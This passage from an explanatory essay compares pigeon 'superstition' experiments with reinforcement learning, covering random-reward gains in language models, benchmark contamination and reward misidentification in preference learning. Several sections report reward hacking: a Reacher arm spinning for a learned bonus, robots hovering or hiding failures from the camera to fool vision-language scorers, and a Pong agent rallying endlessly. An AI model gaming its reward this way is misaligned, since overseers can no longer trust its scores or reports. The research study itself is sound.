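Averaging each update over many episodes also reduces the role of chance. With 100 episodes per update, the typical chance movement of θ in the two-action example falls from 0.25 to 0.025. A bonus of 0.1 still moves θ by 0.0125 per update on average, because the bonus is present in every episode. Averaging therefore weakens habits that come from coincidence, but not habits that the reward favours.

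Larger batches help partly because they mean fewer updates for the same amount of experience, so the policy moves less. Raising the step size in proportion to the batch size brings all the wandering back. Mei and colleagues note that their results still hold with batches of a fixed size, so using such batches does not make natural policy gradient safe.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* describes agents trained with PPO that shared team rewards and could also be penalised for what other players did. A player who happened to jump as a distant teammate scored would get credit for the jump. The developers increased the batch size because of the shared rewards. Over a larger batch, goals should coincide with jumping about as often as with any other irrelevant action. This reasoning is sound, but the paper reports no comparison of batch sizes, so it isn't clear how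 much the larger batches helped.

They put more weight on stopping the agents from choosing actions that the game would not allow at that moment, such as a move that was still recharging, and they describe this as essential to overcoming superstition. An action that the game ignores does nothing, but the learning algorithm can still give it credit or blame. Before the developers blocked such actions, training was unstable, and when they used penalties, the agents eventually stopped doing anything.

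### The agent that waited in a corner

The game agent in *Superstition in the Network* seems at first to have acquired its habit by accidental reinforcement. The researchers trained five agents on the investment game with advantage actor-critic (A2C). All five learned to collect some coins and invest with the Green Banker, who takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock. They waited for the payout in a far corner on the right, and each agent always chose the same one, either top or bottom. The researchers suggest that an agent wandered off after investing, was in the corner by chance when the money arrived, and came to associate the corner with the payout. They present this as an assumption and report no test of it.

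Unlike Skinner's pigeons, the agent had to earn its payout. Going to the corner has no effect on the payout, but it loses the agent points, because the agent could reinvest sooner if it waited beside the banker.

Another possible explanation, based on details in the paper, is that the walk served as a clock. The agent takes about as long to reach the far corner as the banker takes to return. A clock would be useful because the agent must give up points now for a payout 30 ticks later, and A2C relies on its estimates of how promising each screen is to carry credit back over long delays. When the agent walks, its position shows how much time has passed, whereas if it stood still, the screen would look much the same 25 ticks before the payout as one tick before it.

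The order in which the agents learned fits this account. They first learned to avoid all three bankers, who immediately took points from them. They returned to the Green Banker only after they had found a way to predict his payout. They never returned to the other two, who take 60 and 90 ticks to pay. The researchers suggest that on a larger board the agents might have found walks that matched those delays too.

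Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, showed that agents can learn to tell time by moving. Their agents controlled a point of gaze on a screen, saw two flashes, and then had to wait for as long as the gap between the flashes before looking at a target. Agents with a built-in memory kept their gaze almost still during the gap and timed it with a signal inside the network that rose and then fell. Agents without memory also learned the task, though less accurately. Their gaze moved along a fixed path after the first flash and switched after the second to another path that led to the target. The distance it had travelled recorded how much time had passed. The agent would lose reward without this movement, though it would look like a pointless ritual to an observer. The agents in the investment game were probably in a similar position,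 since the standard A2C network sees only the last few frames.

The corner habit may be partly useful and partly accidental. All five agents walked about the same distance, which suggests that the distance was useful. Some went to the top and others to the bottom, as chance should produce if both were equally good. Training new agents with a countdown to the payout on the screen would help to test this explanation. If the walk served only as a clock, the new agents should stay near the banker, whereas accidental reinforcement could still lead them to wait in arbitrary places.

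## The case that reward brings out behaviour already present

A hungry pigeon already has ways of looking for food before any experiment begins. Many researchers who repeated Skinner's experiment concluded that regular feeding brings out this existing behaviour, and that coincidence has little effect on which habits appear. There is a similar dispute about language models, some of which get better at mathematics even when their rewards are random.

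### The habit that gave way to pecking

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons did in every second between meals. An observer pressed buttons for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as turning a quarter circle, flapping the wings or pecking the wall that held the food hopper. Four pigeons each went through two schedules that delivered food whatever they did. One delivered it every 12 seconds, and the other after irregular waits of 3 to 21 seconds, averaging about 8. Two of these birds and two new ones worked on a third schedule, where the first peck at a lit disc after 12 seconds produced the food.

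Once the birds had settled down, each interval between meals had two parts. Just after eating, a bird might turn, flap, peck the floor or sidle along the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities, and they varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, the bird switched to a single behaviour, the terminal response, and usually kept it up until the food came. With one exception, this was pecking at the hopper wall. Making the food depend on a peck barely changed the overall pattern.

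Skinner's feedback loop should strengthen whatever a bird is doing when food arrives. Three of the four birds fed on a timer began by holding their heads in the hopper opening, the behaviour that most often coincided with food. Steele (2019) notes in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that Bird 49 spent over 90 per cent of the last two seconds before food with its head there during its first seven sessions. At 64 meals a session, roughly 400 meals arrived while its head was in the hopper. In the eighth session it pecked the wall instead, and it kept doing so from then on. It had not pecked the wall in earlier sessions, so accidental rewards could not have built up the new habit.

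The exception was Bird 29, which was still holding its head in the hopper after 26 sessions on the irregular schedule. It changed to pecking in its twelfth session on the regular one. No bird that had started pecking changed to a different terminal response.

Coincidence may have helped keep the pecking going, since food now regularly followed a peck, but it does not explain why pecking began. Staddon and Simmelhag considered an explanation from Pavlov's work called stimulus substitution, in which a signal that reliably precedes food comes to produce the same behaviour as food. Food makes pigeons peck, and here the signal would be the time since the last meal. The birds did follow the timing of food closely. The irregular schedule happened to have no waits between 13 and 21 seconds, and two birds let up slightly between about 12 and 17 seconds after a meal. But stimulus substitution would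 not account for a bird that kept its head in the hopper for weeks, and Staddon and Simmelhag did not think it could explain every case.

They proposed a broader account, modelled on evolution, in which one set of principles determines which behaviours a situation produces, and reward then selects among them by eliminating the others. Two earlier findings were consistent with this account. Williams and Williams found in 1969 that pigeons peck a lit disc that signals food even if pecking it cancels the food. Steele also recalls a raccoon that Breland and Breland trained to exchange a coin for food, which spent its time "washing" the coin and so delayed its meal.

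### Nine experiments in a larger cage

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, mostly with four pigeons at a time and food every 15 seconds. In the first, all four birds behaved almost identically. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then came back and bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped their breasts against the hopper wall until the next meal. This wall-directed behaviour appeared within the first two sessions. It did not include pecking, which is awkward for stimulus substitution as well as for Skinner. (Some pecking did appear later, in one bird of another strain and in two birds that had 50 sessions of training.)

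Skinner's list of habits included several of these movements, such as swinging the head and stepping from side to side. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that he watched his birds early in training, when their behaviour varied more, and noted any movement that became frequent without recording when in the interval it occurred. Birds circle just after a meal and bob their heads mostly just before one, but on Skinner's list these look like the separate habits of different birds. Timberlake and Lucas did see individual styles, with some birds scratching at the wall more and others swinging their necks more.

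Behaviour this similar is unlikely to be caused mainly by coincidence, and Timberlake and Lucas tested this more directly. For three days, they rewarded two new birds for pecking the wall and two for turning in circles. When they switched to delivering food on a timer, each bird was still performing its trained movement often, so food should often have followed it by chance. The movement still declined rapidly and wall-directed behaviour took over, although the birds trained to turn continued to move about more than the others.

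They also repeated Skinner's test of stopping the food and restarting it. Skinner's hopping bird had eventually developed a different habit after the food resumed. Their four birds stood almost motionless after 12 sessions without food, then quickly returned to the same wall-directed behaviour when the timed food restarted. Other birds could bring food sooner by staying near the hopper. If accidental rewards had been maintaining that behaviour, making food depend on it should have increased it sharply, but there was no consistent increase.

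The hardest test for Skinner's theory was an omission test, which withholds reward whenever the behaviour occurs. Four new birds lost their next meal if they came within 8 centimetres of the hopper area, except in the few seconds after eating. All four developed wall-directed behaviour even though it lost them food. One bird continued, two did it less over the following days, and the fourth soon began standing still some distance to the side.

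The habit prevented food, so it can't have started because food followed it. Its appearance in all four birds is therefore strong evidence that the feeding itself brought it out. Its decline in three of them shows that consequences mattered too, but those birds replaced it with circling or standing aside, which other pigeons had already shown on the ordinary timed feeding schedule.

Timberlake and Lucas finally moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds mostly circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for scattered seed. The other two still spent much of their time at a wall. This result is the most direct support for the idea that the habits are pieces of foraging behaviour and that the layout of the cage helps determine which ones appear.

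A defender of Skinner could accept all this and argue that feeding starts the habit while coincidence maintains it. Timberlake and Lucas reply that birds should then behave alike at first and diverge as each experiences different coincidences. They had the impression that behaviour instead varied more at first and then converged, but they did not measure this precisely.

### Contiguity without contingency

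If the habits come from foraging, species that forage differently should have different habits. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons when fed on timed schedules. Chickens on the same schedules did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when they look for food.

Accidental reinforcement has been just as hard to produce in people. Ono gave 20 students three levers and delivered rewards regardless of what they did, at fixed or variable intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds. Only three students developed consistent superstitions. In a more recent experiment by Rey and colleagues, three of nine students temporarily responded more under such a schedule, but the effect did not recur in the same students. Human results are also hard to interpret because people form theories about what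 earns the reward and act on them.

A more basic problem concerns Skinner's claim that timing is enough. The contingency between a behaviour and a reward is a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(reward | behaviour) − P(reward | no behaviour)

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then delivers food in 10 per cent of the seconds when it presses and 10 per cent of the seconds when it doesn't. Food still comes right after many presses, so there is contiguity, but the contingency is zero because pressing no longer makes food more likely. If contiguity were enough to maintain the behaviour, the rat should keep pressing. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite experiments in which neutral contingencies like this one suppressed the behaviour.

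Therapists use the same principle. If a child hits out to get attention, they may give attention on a timer, and the hitting usually declines. On Skinner's theory, the timer should often reward a blow by accident and so strengthen the hitting, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez found few reports of this. According to a study they quote, the rare cases that looked like accidental reinforcement reversed quickly once therapists withheld any scheduled reward that would have come within a few seconds after the behaviour. That is consistent with coincidence being the cause, so accidental reinforcement seems to occur in people, though uncommonly.

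Even so, a learning algorithm can reinforce behaviour that only coincides with reward. A single REINFORCE update responds to contiguity, and only the average over many updates reflects contingency. Pigeons may have a learning rule that handles coincidence better than REINFORCE does.

### What remains of Skinner's account

Skinner was probably wrong about where his birds' habits came from, but past rewards can leave a useless behaviour in place. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) found this in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, using two cameras to track the heads of three pigeons 30 times a second. The birds first got food every 15 seconds whatever they did, and developed the familiar movements along the feeder wall. The researchers then made food depend on an arbitrary act, raising the head into an invisible sphere 3 centimetres across near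 the back of the cage. None of the birds had done this before.

When the free food returned, the birds tended to set off after each meal towards the place where the sphere had been, rather than simply going back to their old pattern. They then returned to the feeder wall several seconds before the next meal. Two birds did this reliably, and the third made shorter and less regular trips. The birds were still making these trips at the end of this phase, after 20 to 33 sessions in which the trips had earned them nothing.

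The earlier training therefore shaped what the birds did early in the interval, while the wall behaviour occupied the moments just before food. Skinner's theory predicts the strongest effect in those last moments. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the whole sequence may have become a superstitious chain, in which food rewards the trip and the return together. If they are right, coincidence can help preserve a habit that once earned real rewards. The evidence that coincidence can turn an arbitrary movement into a new habit is much weaker.

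### Coin-toss rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on mathematics with a program that checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried several rewards with little or no connection to correctness, including random ones. Random rewards are the closest equivalent of Skinner's clock, because nothing the model writes can affect the reward.

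*Spurious Rewards* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, and base versions of Llama got worse.

The designers want right answers, so these gains are not superstitions. But the reward contained no information about which answers were right, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified behaviour from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often uses code reasoning, which means that it writes out a program that is never run while solving a problem. It did so more often after training with random rewards.

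Theory predicts no steady progress from a coin toss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards and explain that purely random errors scale the learning signal by

J = 1 − (rate of rewarding wrong answers) − (rate of rejecting right ones)

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A coin toss rewards half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, so its J is 0 and the policy should only drift, like the policy of the arm that received the same reward for shaking as for staying still. Explaining the gains therefore requires a reason why the drift would tend towards right answers.

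Part of the gain may come from how the researchers measured it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in official releases and standardised tests, and found discrepancies. If a model's starting score is understated, training can appear to teach it mathematics when it has only learned to present its answers properly. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post about the same project, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent compared with the default prompt, without any training. Much of the ability was evidently already present and easy to bring out.

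### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safety limit in PPO, GRPO and related algorithms. These algorithms collect a batch of answers and may update the policy on it several times, so they need some way to stop the policy from moving too far on old data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), let r be its new probability divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage, meaning its reward compared with the group average. The algorithm maximises

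min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip keeps r within the stated limits and ε is often 0.2. If the answer did better than average, the update raises the token's probability but stops pushing once r passes 1.2. If the answer did worse, the update lowers it and stops pushing at 0.8.

The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before updates stop raising it, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall below its lower limit, where only updates that raise its probability still have an effect. Upward and downward updates otherwise balance when rewards are random, so the limits make very common tokens more likely on average. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to write. If the model's usual approach to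 a problem is good, its score should rise.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that this effect is too small. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. When they removed clipping, the model often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse.

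The model's answers became steadily more uniform with clipping and more varied without it. But scores could rise in either case, so greater uniformity can't be the general cause of the gains. These experiments are strong evidence that clipping isn't the main cause, although it may strengthen existing habits in settings where it is active more often.

### Leaked test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for problems published after its training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this and hypothesises that random rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

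A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen because the ending is obvious. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this happens by testing seven models on recent competition problems. When models received the first 80 per cent of each problem, the exact-match test gave false alarms on 8.6 per cent of the problems, since such problems typically end in a short request like "Find m+n". When models received 60 per cent or less, the test gave no false alarms. Wu and colleagues' main result used 60 per cent, so this criticism does not undermine it.

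Anand then counted only the MATH-500 problems that a model could complete closely and that models from other families generally could not. At 60 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a relative of the maths model, met this standard on 11.4 per cent of problems, while no model from another family exceeded 1.6 per cent. Qwen2.5 models therefore seem to have memorised part of the test.

The gains did not necessarily come from memory. When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen maths model that may have seen the same problems, random rewards did not produce similar gains. Random rewards did improve a version of Llama trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against contamination, but they also report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500. A test for memorised text would not settle whether leaked problems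 contributed, because Anand found almost no recall in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers in the same way, even when they started from heavily contaminated Qwen models. Such models may keep the benefit of leaked problems without being able to recite them.

### Model strength and training history

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and n are correct. With accurate rewards and the group average subtracted, the correct answers together receive a push of

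n(1 − n/16)

which is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. Random rewards replace this push with noise. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall damage, and calculate that both its average size and its variance are smaller for the model with fourteen correct answers. A strong model should therefore train more smoothly.

The calculation explains why a strong model suffers less damage better than it explains why the model improves. The average push towards correct answers under random rewards is still zero. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with two correct answers out of 16 suffers the same average damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that accidental rewards for wrong answers make up a smaller share of a strong model's damage, but this doesn't explain the improvement either.

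Their experiments do fit the general idea. Without clipping, the strengthened Llama rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its updates grew uncontrollably and its score fell sharply. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, also improved early in training on hard competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had gained on easier problems, fluctuated with little improvement on the hard ones.

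Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have published copies saved at many points during its training. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, early in mid-training, a stage that concentrates on high-quality and task-focused text. Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

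When trained on answers written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When trained on answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' calculation depends on how many of the answers are correct. That number was the same for both learners, so the calculation can't explain why the later copy gained more. Something in the later copy made it respond more to the same training.

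The problems were newly generated arithmetic questions, so leaked test answers can't easily explain these gains. Wu and colleagues had also tested other models on new arithmetic problems and found steady improvement only with correct rewards. Both results are possible if a model's response to rewards depends on its training history, as it did in OLMo-2. When copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training were each trained on their own answers, one from early pretraining gained almost nothing, even from correct rewards. The copy from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. A copy from early in mid-training started at 13.5 per cent and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

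The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight finished between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent and account for most of the gain, and across twelve copies from mid-training the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. This looks a good deal like drift. A model that starts at 13.5 per cent has far more room to rise than to fall, so drift alone could raise its average. But the copy from the end of pretraining had even more room to rise and hardly moved, so the drift must have depended on something in the later copy.

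The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve, and trained another mid-training copy with random rewards. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real questions. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23 per cent. The instruction apparently got the model to produce its mathematical routines, and random updates could then make some of them more reliable. How they do so is still unclear, and Gupta and Joshi treat the cause of random-reward gains as an open question.

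### Foraging habits and pretraining

Neither feeding on a timer nor rewarding at random favours any particular behaviour, so what emerges depends on the learner's history and surroundings. Pigeons and chickens respond differently to the same feeding schedule, and Qwen and Llama respond differently to the same random rewards. Moving the food hopper to the floor brought out circling, much as the maths instruction brought out mathematical routines. Clipping, contamination and model strength are competing explanations for the gains, but under all three, the improvement comes from something already in the model before the random rewards began.

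The comparison between pigeons and language models fails because reward acts differently on each. A pigeon sees and eats its reward, and regular feeding can directly trigger searching. A language model's reward is a number in the training algorithm and never appears in the text the model reads. The prompt elicits what the model writes, and the reward can only change the probability of what it has already written. The omission test is therefore a poor guide to agents, because a policy-gradient update has no equivalent of the response that made Timberlake and Lucas's birds approach a hopper even when doing so lost them food.

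The repertoires also have different origins. The bird's foraging habits survived because they fed its ancestors, whereas pretraining fits a model to whatever its text contains, which may include the answers to the test. On the other hand, researchers can save a model, change its training history and train it again, which they cannot do with a species.

If the robot arm's shake came from its prior repertoire, it should appear in arms that first imitated a person with an unsteady hand but not in arms that imitated a steadier person. The same shake in every run would be weaker evidence, because a learned reward can score shaking higher than other movements, and every arm trained on it might then learn to shake. Timberlake and Lucas could infer a shared repertoire from their birds' shared habits because the hopper delivered the same food whatever the birds did.

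## The case that the learned reward itself pays for the behaviour

A reward model can learn to give shaking a high score even if every human judgement in its training data is sound. Suppose people watch clips of robot arms and prefer those in which the arm grips the cup. If the arms that gripped it also happened to shake, the judgements are consistent with a preference for gripping, for shaking or for both. An arm trained on the resulting reward may then shake because shaking raises its score. The error would be in the reward, since the learning algorithm worked correctly.

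### Three rewards that fit the same labels

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used to predict preferences between clips is known as the Bradley-Terry model. If R_A and R_B are the rewards of two clips, each summed over its steps, the probability that a person prefers clip B is

P(B over A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The formula uses only each clip's total reward, so two reward functions that give every clip the same total fit the labels equally well, even if they divide that total differently among the steps.

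Suppose the data consist of 100 pairs. One clip in each pair shows the arm shaking for five steps and then gripping the cup, which completes the task. The other shows it doing neither. People choose the successful clip 88 times. A reward of 2 for the grip fits these labels as well as any reward can, because a difference of 2 between totals predicts a preference of 88 per cent. A reward of 0.4 for each step of shaking fits just as well, and so does 0.2 per step of shaking plus 1 for the grip. The three rewards differ greatly, however, on behaviour that the clips never showed. In an episode of 50 steps, ignoring discounting, the totals are:

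| Learned reward | 5 steps of shaking, then grip | Grip only | 49 steps of shaking, then grip | 50 steps of shaking, no grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for the grip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 per step of shaking, 1 for the grip | 2 | 1 | 10.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 per step of shaking | 2 | 0 | 19.6 | 20 |

If the reward is only for gripping the cup, shaking gains the arm nothing. If it is only for shaking, the arm gets the most reward by shaking throughout and never touching the cup, which is plain reward hacking. If the reward is for both, the arm still grips the cup but first shakes for as long as it can, which is a superstition in the broad sense.

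More pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between these rewards, and weight decay, a common training setting that pushes a network towards small weights, can favour the wrong one. In a model with one weight for a step of shaking and one for the grip, the smallest weights that give the right total are about 0.38 for shaking and 0.08 for the grip. The shake then receives 1.92 of the 2 points because it lasts for five steps and the grip for one. Comparing a clip of a grip without a shake with a clip of a five-step shake without a grip would help. The reward for gripping predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose the grip, the reward for shaking predicts 12 per cent, and the mixed reward predicts 50 per cent.

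Comparisons can therefore settle the question if they cover enough behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The errors are useful because their frequency shows how much better one stretch is than another, whereas error-free choices show only which is better.

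People may violate the formula's assumptions by overlooking part of a clip or falling back on a default choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. Using a larger network or collecting more comparisons of the same passive kind does not remove this ambiguity.

### A spinning arm with 97 per cent accuracy

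Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts unseen preferences well but leads to bad behaviour if an agent maximises it. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

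For each task, they trained an expert on a hand-written true reward, then replaced some or all of its actions with random ones to get recordings of varying quality. They paired 324 recordings in every possible way and used the true reward to label the resulting 52,326 comparisons. They then fitted a reward network to the labels and trained new agents on the learned reward for a million steps, with three random seeds per task.

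| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the agent trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the competent agent did, so poor training does not explain the failures. In Reacher, it earned a learned reward of 45.0 against the competent agent's 3.4, while its true reward was −42.7 against −5.6.

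The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed has no effect on the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the network had learned a small bonus for it. The arm eventually reached speeds far above any in the recordings, and at those speeds the bonus became large. When the folded arm wasn't spinning, the network correctly scored it below a successful reach.

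In Feeding, the spoon moved towards the head and sometimes behind it. The network had learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the lips. In most recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where signed and absolute distance are equal. The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

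None of these behaviours is superstitious in the strict sense, because the learned reward increased with each of them. The spinning is better described as reward hacking, because it replaced the reaching altogether. The spoon's path comes from an error about a relevant feature, the distance to the mouth. The circling comes closest to a superstition in the broad sense, because the robot added a useless movement to one that the task requires, but it rarely managed to scratch the itch.

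Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. This improved performance on Reacher dramatically, and performance fell almost linearly as they put more of those inputs back. Removal did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the distance itself.

Simulated labelling errors, such as flipping one label in ten or skipping pairs in which both clips were poor, also did harm. The agents' performance collapsed while the learned rewards' accuracy stayed high, and some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent produced worse agents than others with 98.5 per cent.

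The result most relevant to useless habits came from hiding the food from the reward network for Feeding. The agent then succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when the network could observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. Without it, the network put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affects the true reward. A reward model that cannot observe the real cause of people's preferences may therefore reward incidental movements.

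More data helped in some tasks. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3 per cent. A larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs also did little for Itch Scratching, which improved sharply only when the researchers gave the network a direct signal that a scratch had occurred. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the learned reward was roughly right with the larger datasets. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly.

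The researchers chose tasks that show misidentification, so their success rates don't indicate how common it is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) lists an earlier example, a Pong agent from 2017 that kept hitting the ball back and forth under a learned reward instead of winning the point. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that in three games, agents trained on a finished, frozen reward model did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. This fits the coverage argument, because new comparisons can include any odd behaviour the agent has just developed.

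### Calm water and coloured cubes

Later studies built the misleading correlation into the data on purpose. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal, in some tasks carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a good sign of success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

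In the simplest of these tasks, standard preference learning gave an average return of 12.9 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Returns varied this much mainly because the learned reward favoured the irrelevant feature instead of the goal in some runs and not in others. A method that chose informative recordings and ranked them all in one order averaged 18.1, with a standard deviation of 2.2, although the statistical evidence for its advantage is modest. An agent that stops short of the goal to calm its water has abandoned the task. If it paused on the way and then walked on, the pause would be a superstition in the broad sense, but the study measured returns and did not count pauses.

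In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. The reward model judged 98 per cent of pairs like those in training correctly, but only 54 per cent once the researchers swapped the colours. When it worked from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so it usually scored the wrong cube higher. The drop varied between tasks. For pushing a cube, the model without images was still 99 per cent accurate after the swap.

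Raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard methods, as expected from the shaking-arm calculation. Giving a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger", helped more. With two tasks in the training data, adding reasons raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 60 to 82 per cent. However, a program generated the reasons, and people may give vaguer ones.

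In another test, the preferred clips for one task had a blue background and the others a grey one, while a second task had the opposite colours. When the colours were swapped, accuracy fell to 23 per cent on the first task and 11 per cent on the second. This error would make the reward inaccurate but would not create a habit, because a robot arm cannot change its background. A misleading feature can reinforce a habit only if the agent can influence it, as it can with joint speed or the ripples in a glass. A language model can also easily change the length and style of its answers, both of which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names as misleading features.

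### Robots scored from video

Vision-language models judge a robot by how the scene looks, and a scene can look right before the task is done. Estimating progress is harder than recognising success, according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), because the model has to place each moment within a longer task. *Dream2Reward* (2026) warns that a progress score may stay high after a wrong move. In *RoboReward* (2026), for example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed to judge robots' progress, gave the maximum score to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

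If the robot's reward at each step is the model's score, hovering at a score of 0.8 for 50 steps earns 40 points. Designers can instead reward only increases in the score. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that with discounting, this reward still favours reaching a high score quickly and staying there, and concludes that the robot may stall instead of finishing. But if the model gave the finished task the highest score, finishing would still earn a little more than stalling. The robot therefore has a reason to stall only when the model scores some unfinished position at least as high as the finished task.

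In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks with a model's progress score as the only reward. Robots reached 50 per cent success on only seven tasks with GPT-5 as the scorer and five with Gemini, both from model generations that have since been replaced. They mostly failed by earning high scores for attempts that achieved almost nothing. The scorers gave credit for a grasp when the robot was only close to the object, or for lifting the object when it was hidden from view, and the robots learned to produce those images. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes the same pattern in the Assemble-Nut task, where the predicted reward climbed throughout training but the robot never succeeded.

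In a hand review of 100 attempts, false detections of success were the main cause of 42 per cent of failures with GPT-5 as the scorer, 38 per cent with Gemini-3-Pro and 9 per cent with the researchers' own scorer, SOLE-R1. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached 50 per cent success on 24 tasks. SOLE-R1's training videos included clumsy and failed attempts. When the researchers trained a version almost entirely on expert videos, robots again learned to hover near objects, line up with them or hide their failures from the camera.

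Some robots trained with SOLE-R1 repeated useless movements even though their scores stayed low. They hovered near an object, kept tapping a handle, or repeatedly released and regrasped something. The learned reward hardly increased with these movements, so among the robot studies they are the best candidates for superstition in the strict sense. But the robots may also have been fumbling because they never found a better behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the movements to a weak reward signal, and nobody suppressed them to see whether either reward changed.

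### The wrong drawer

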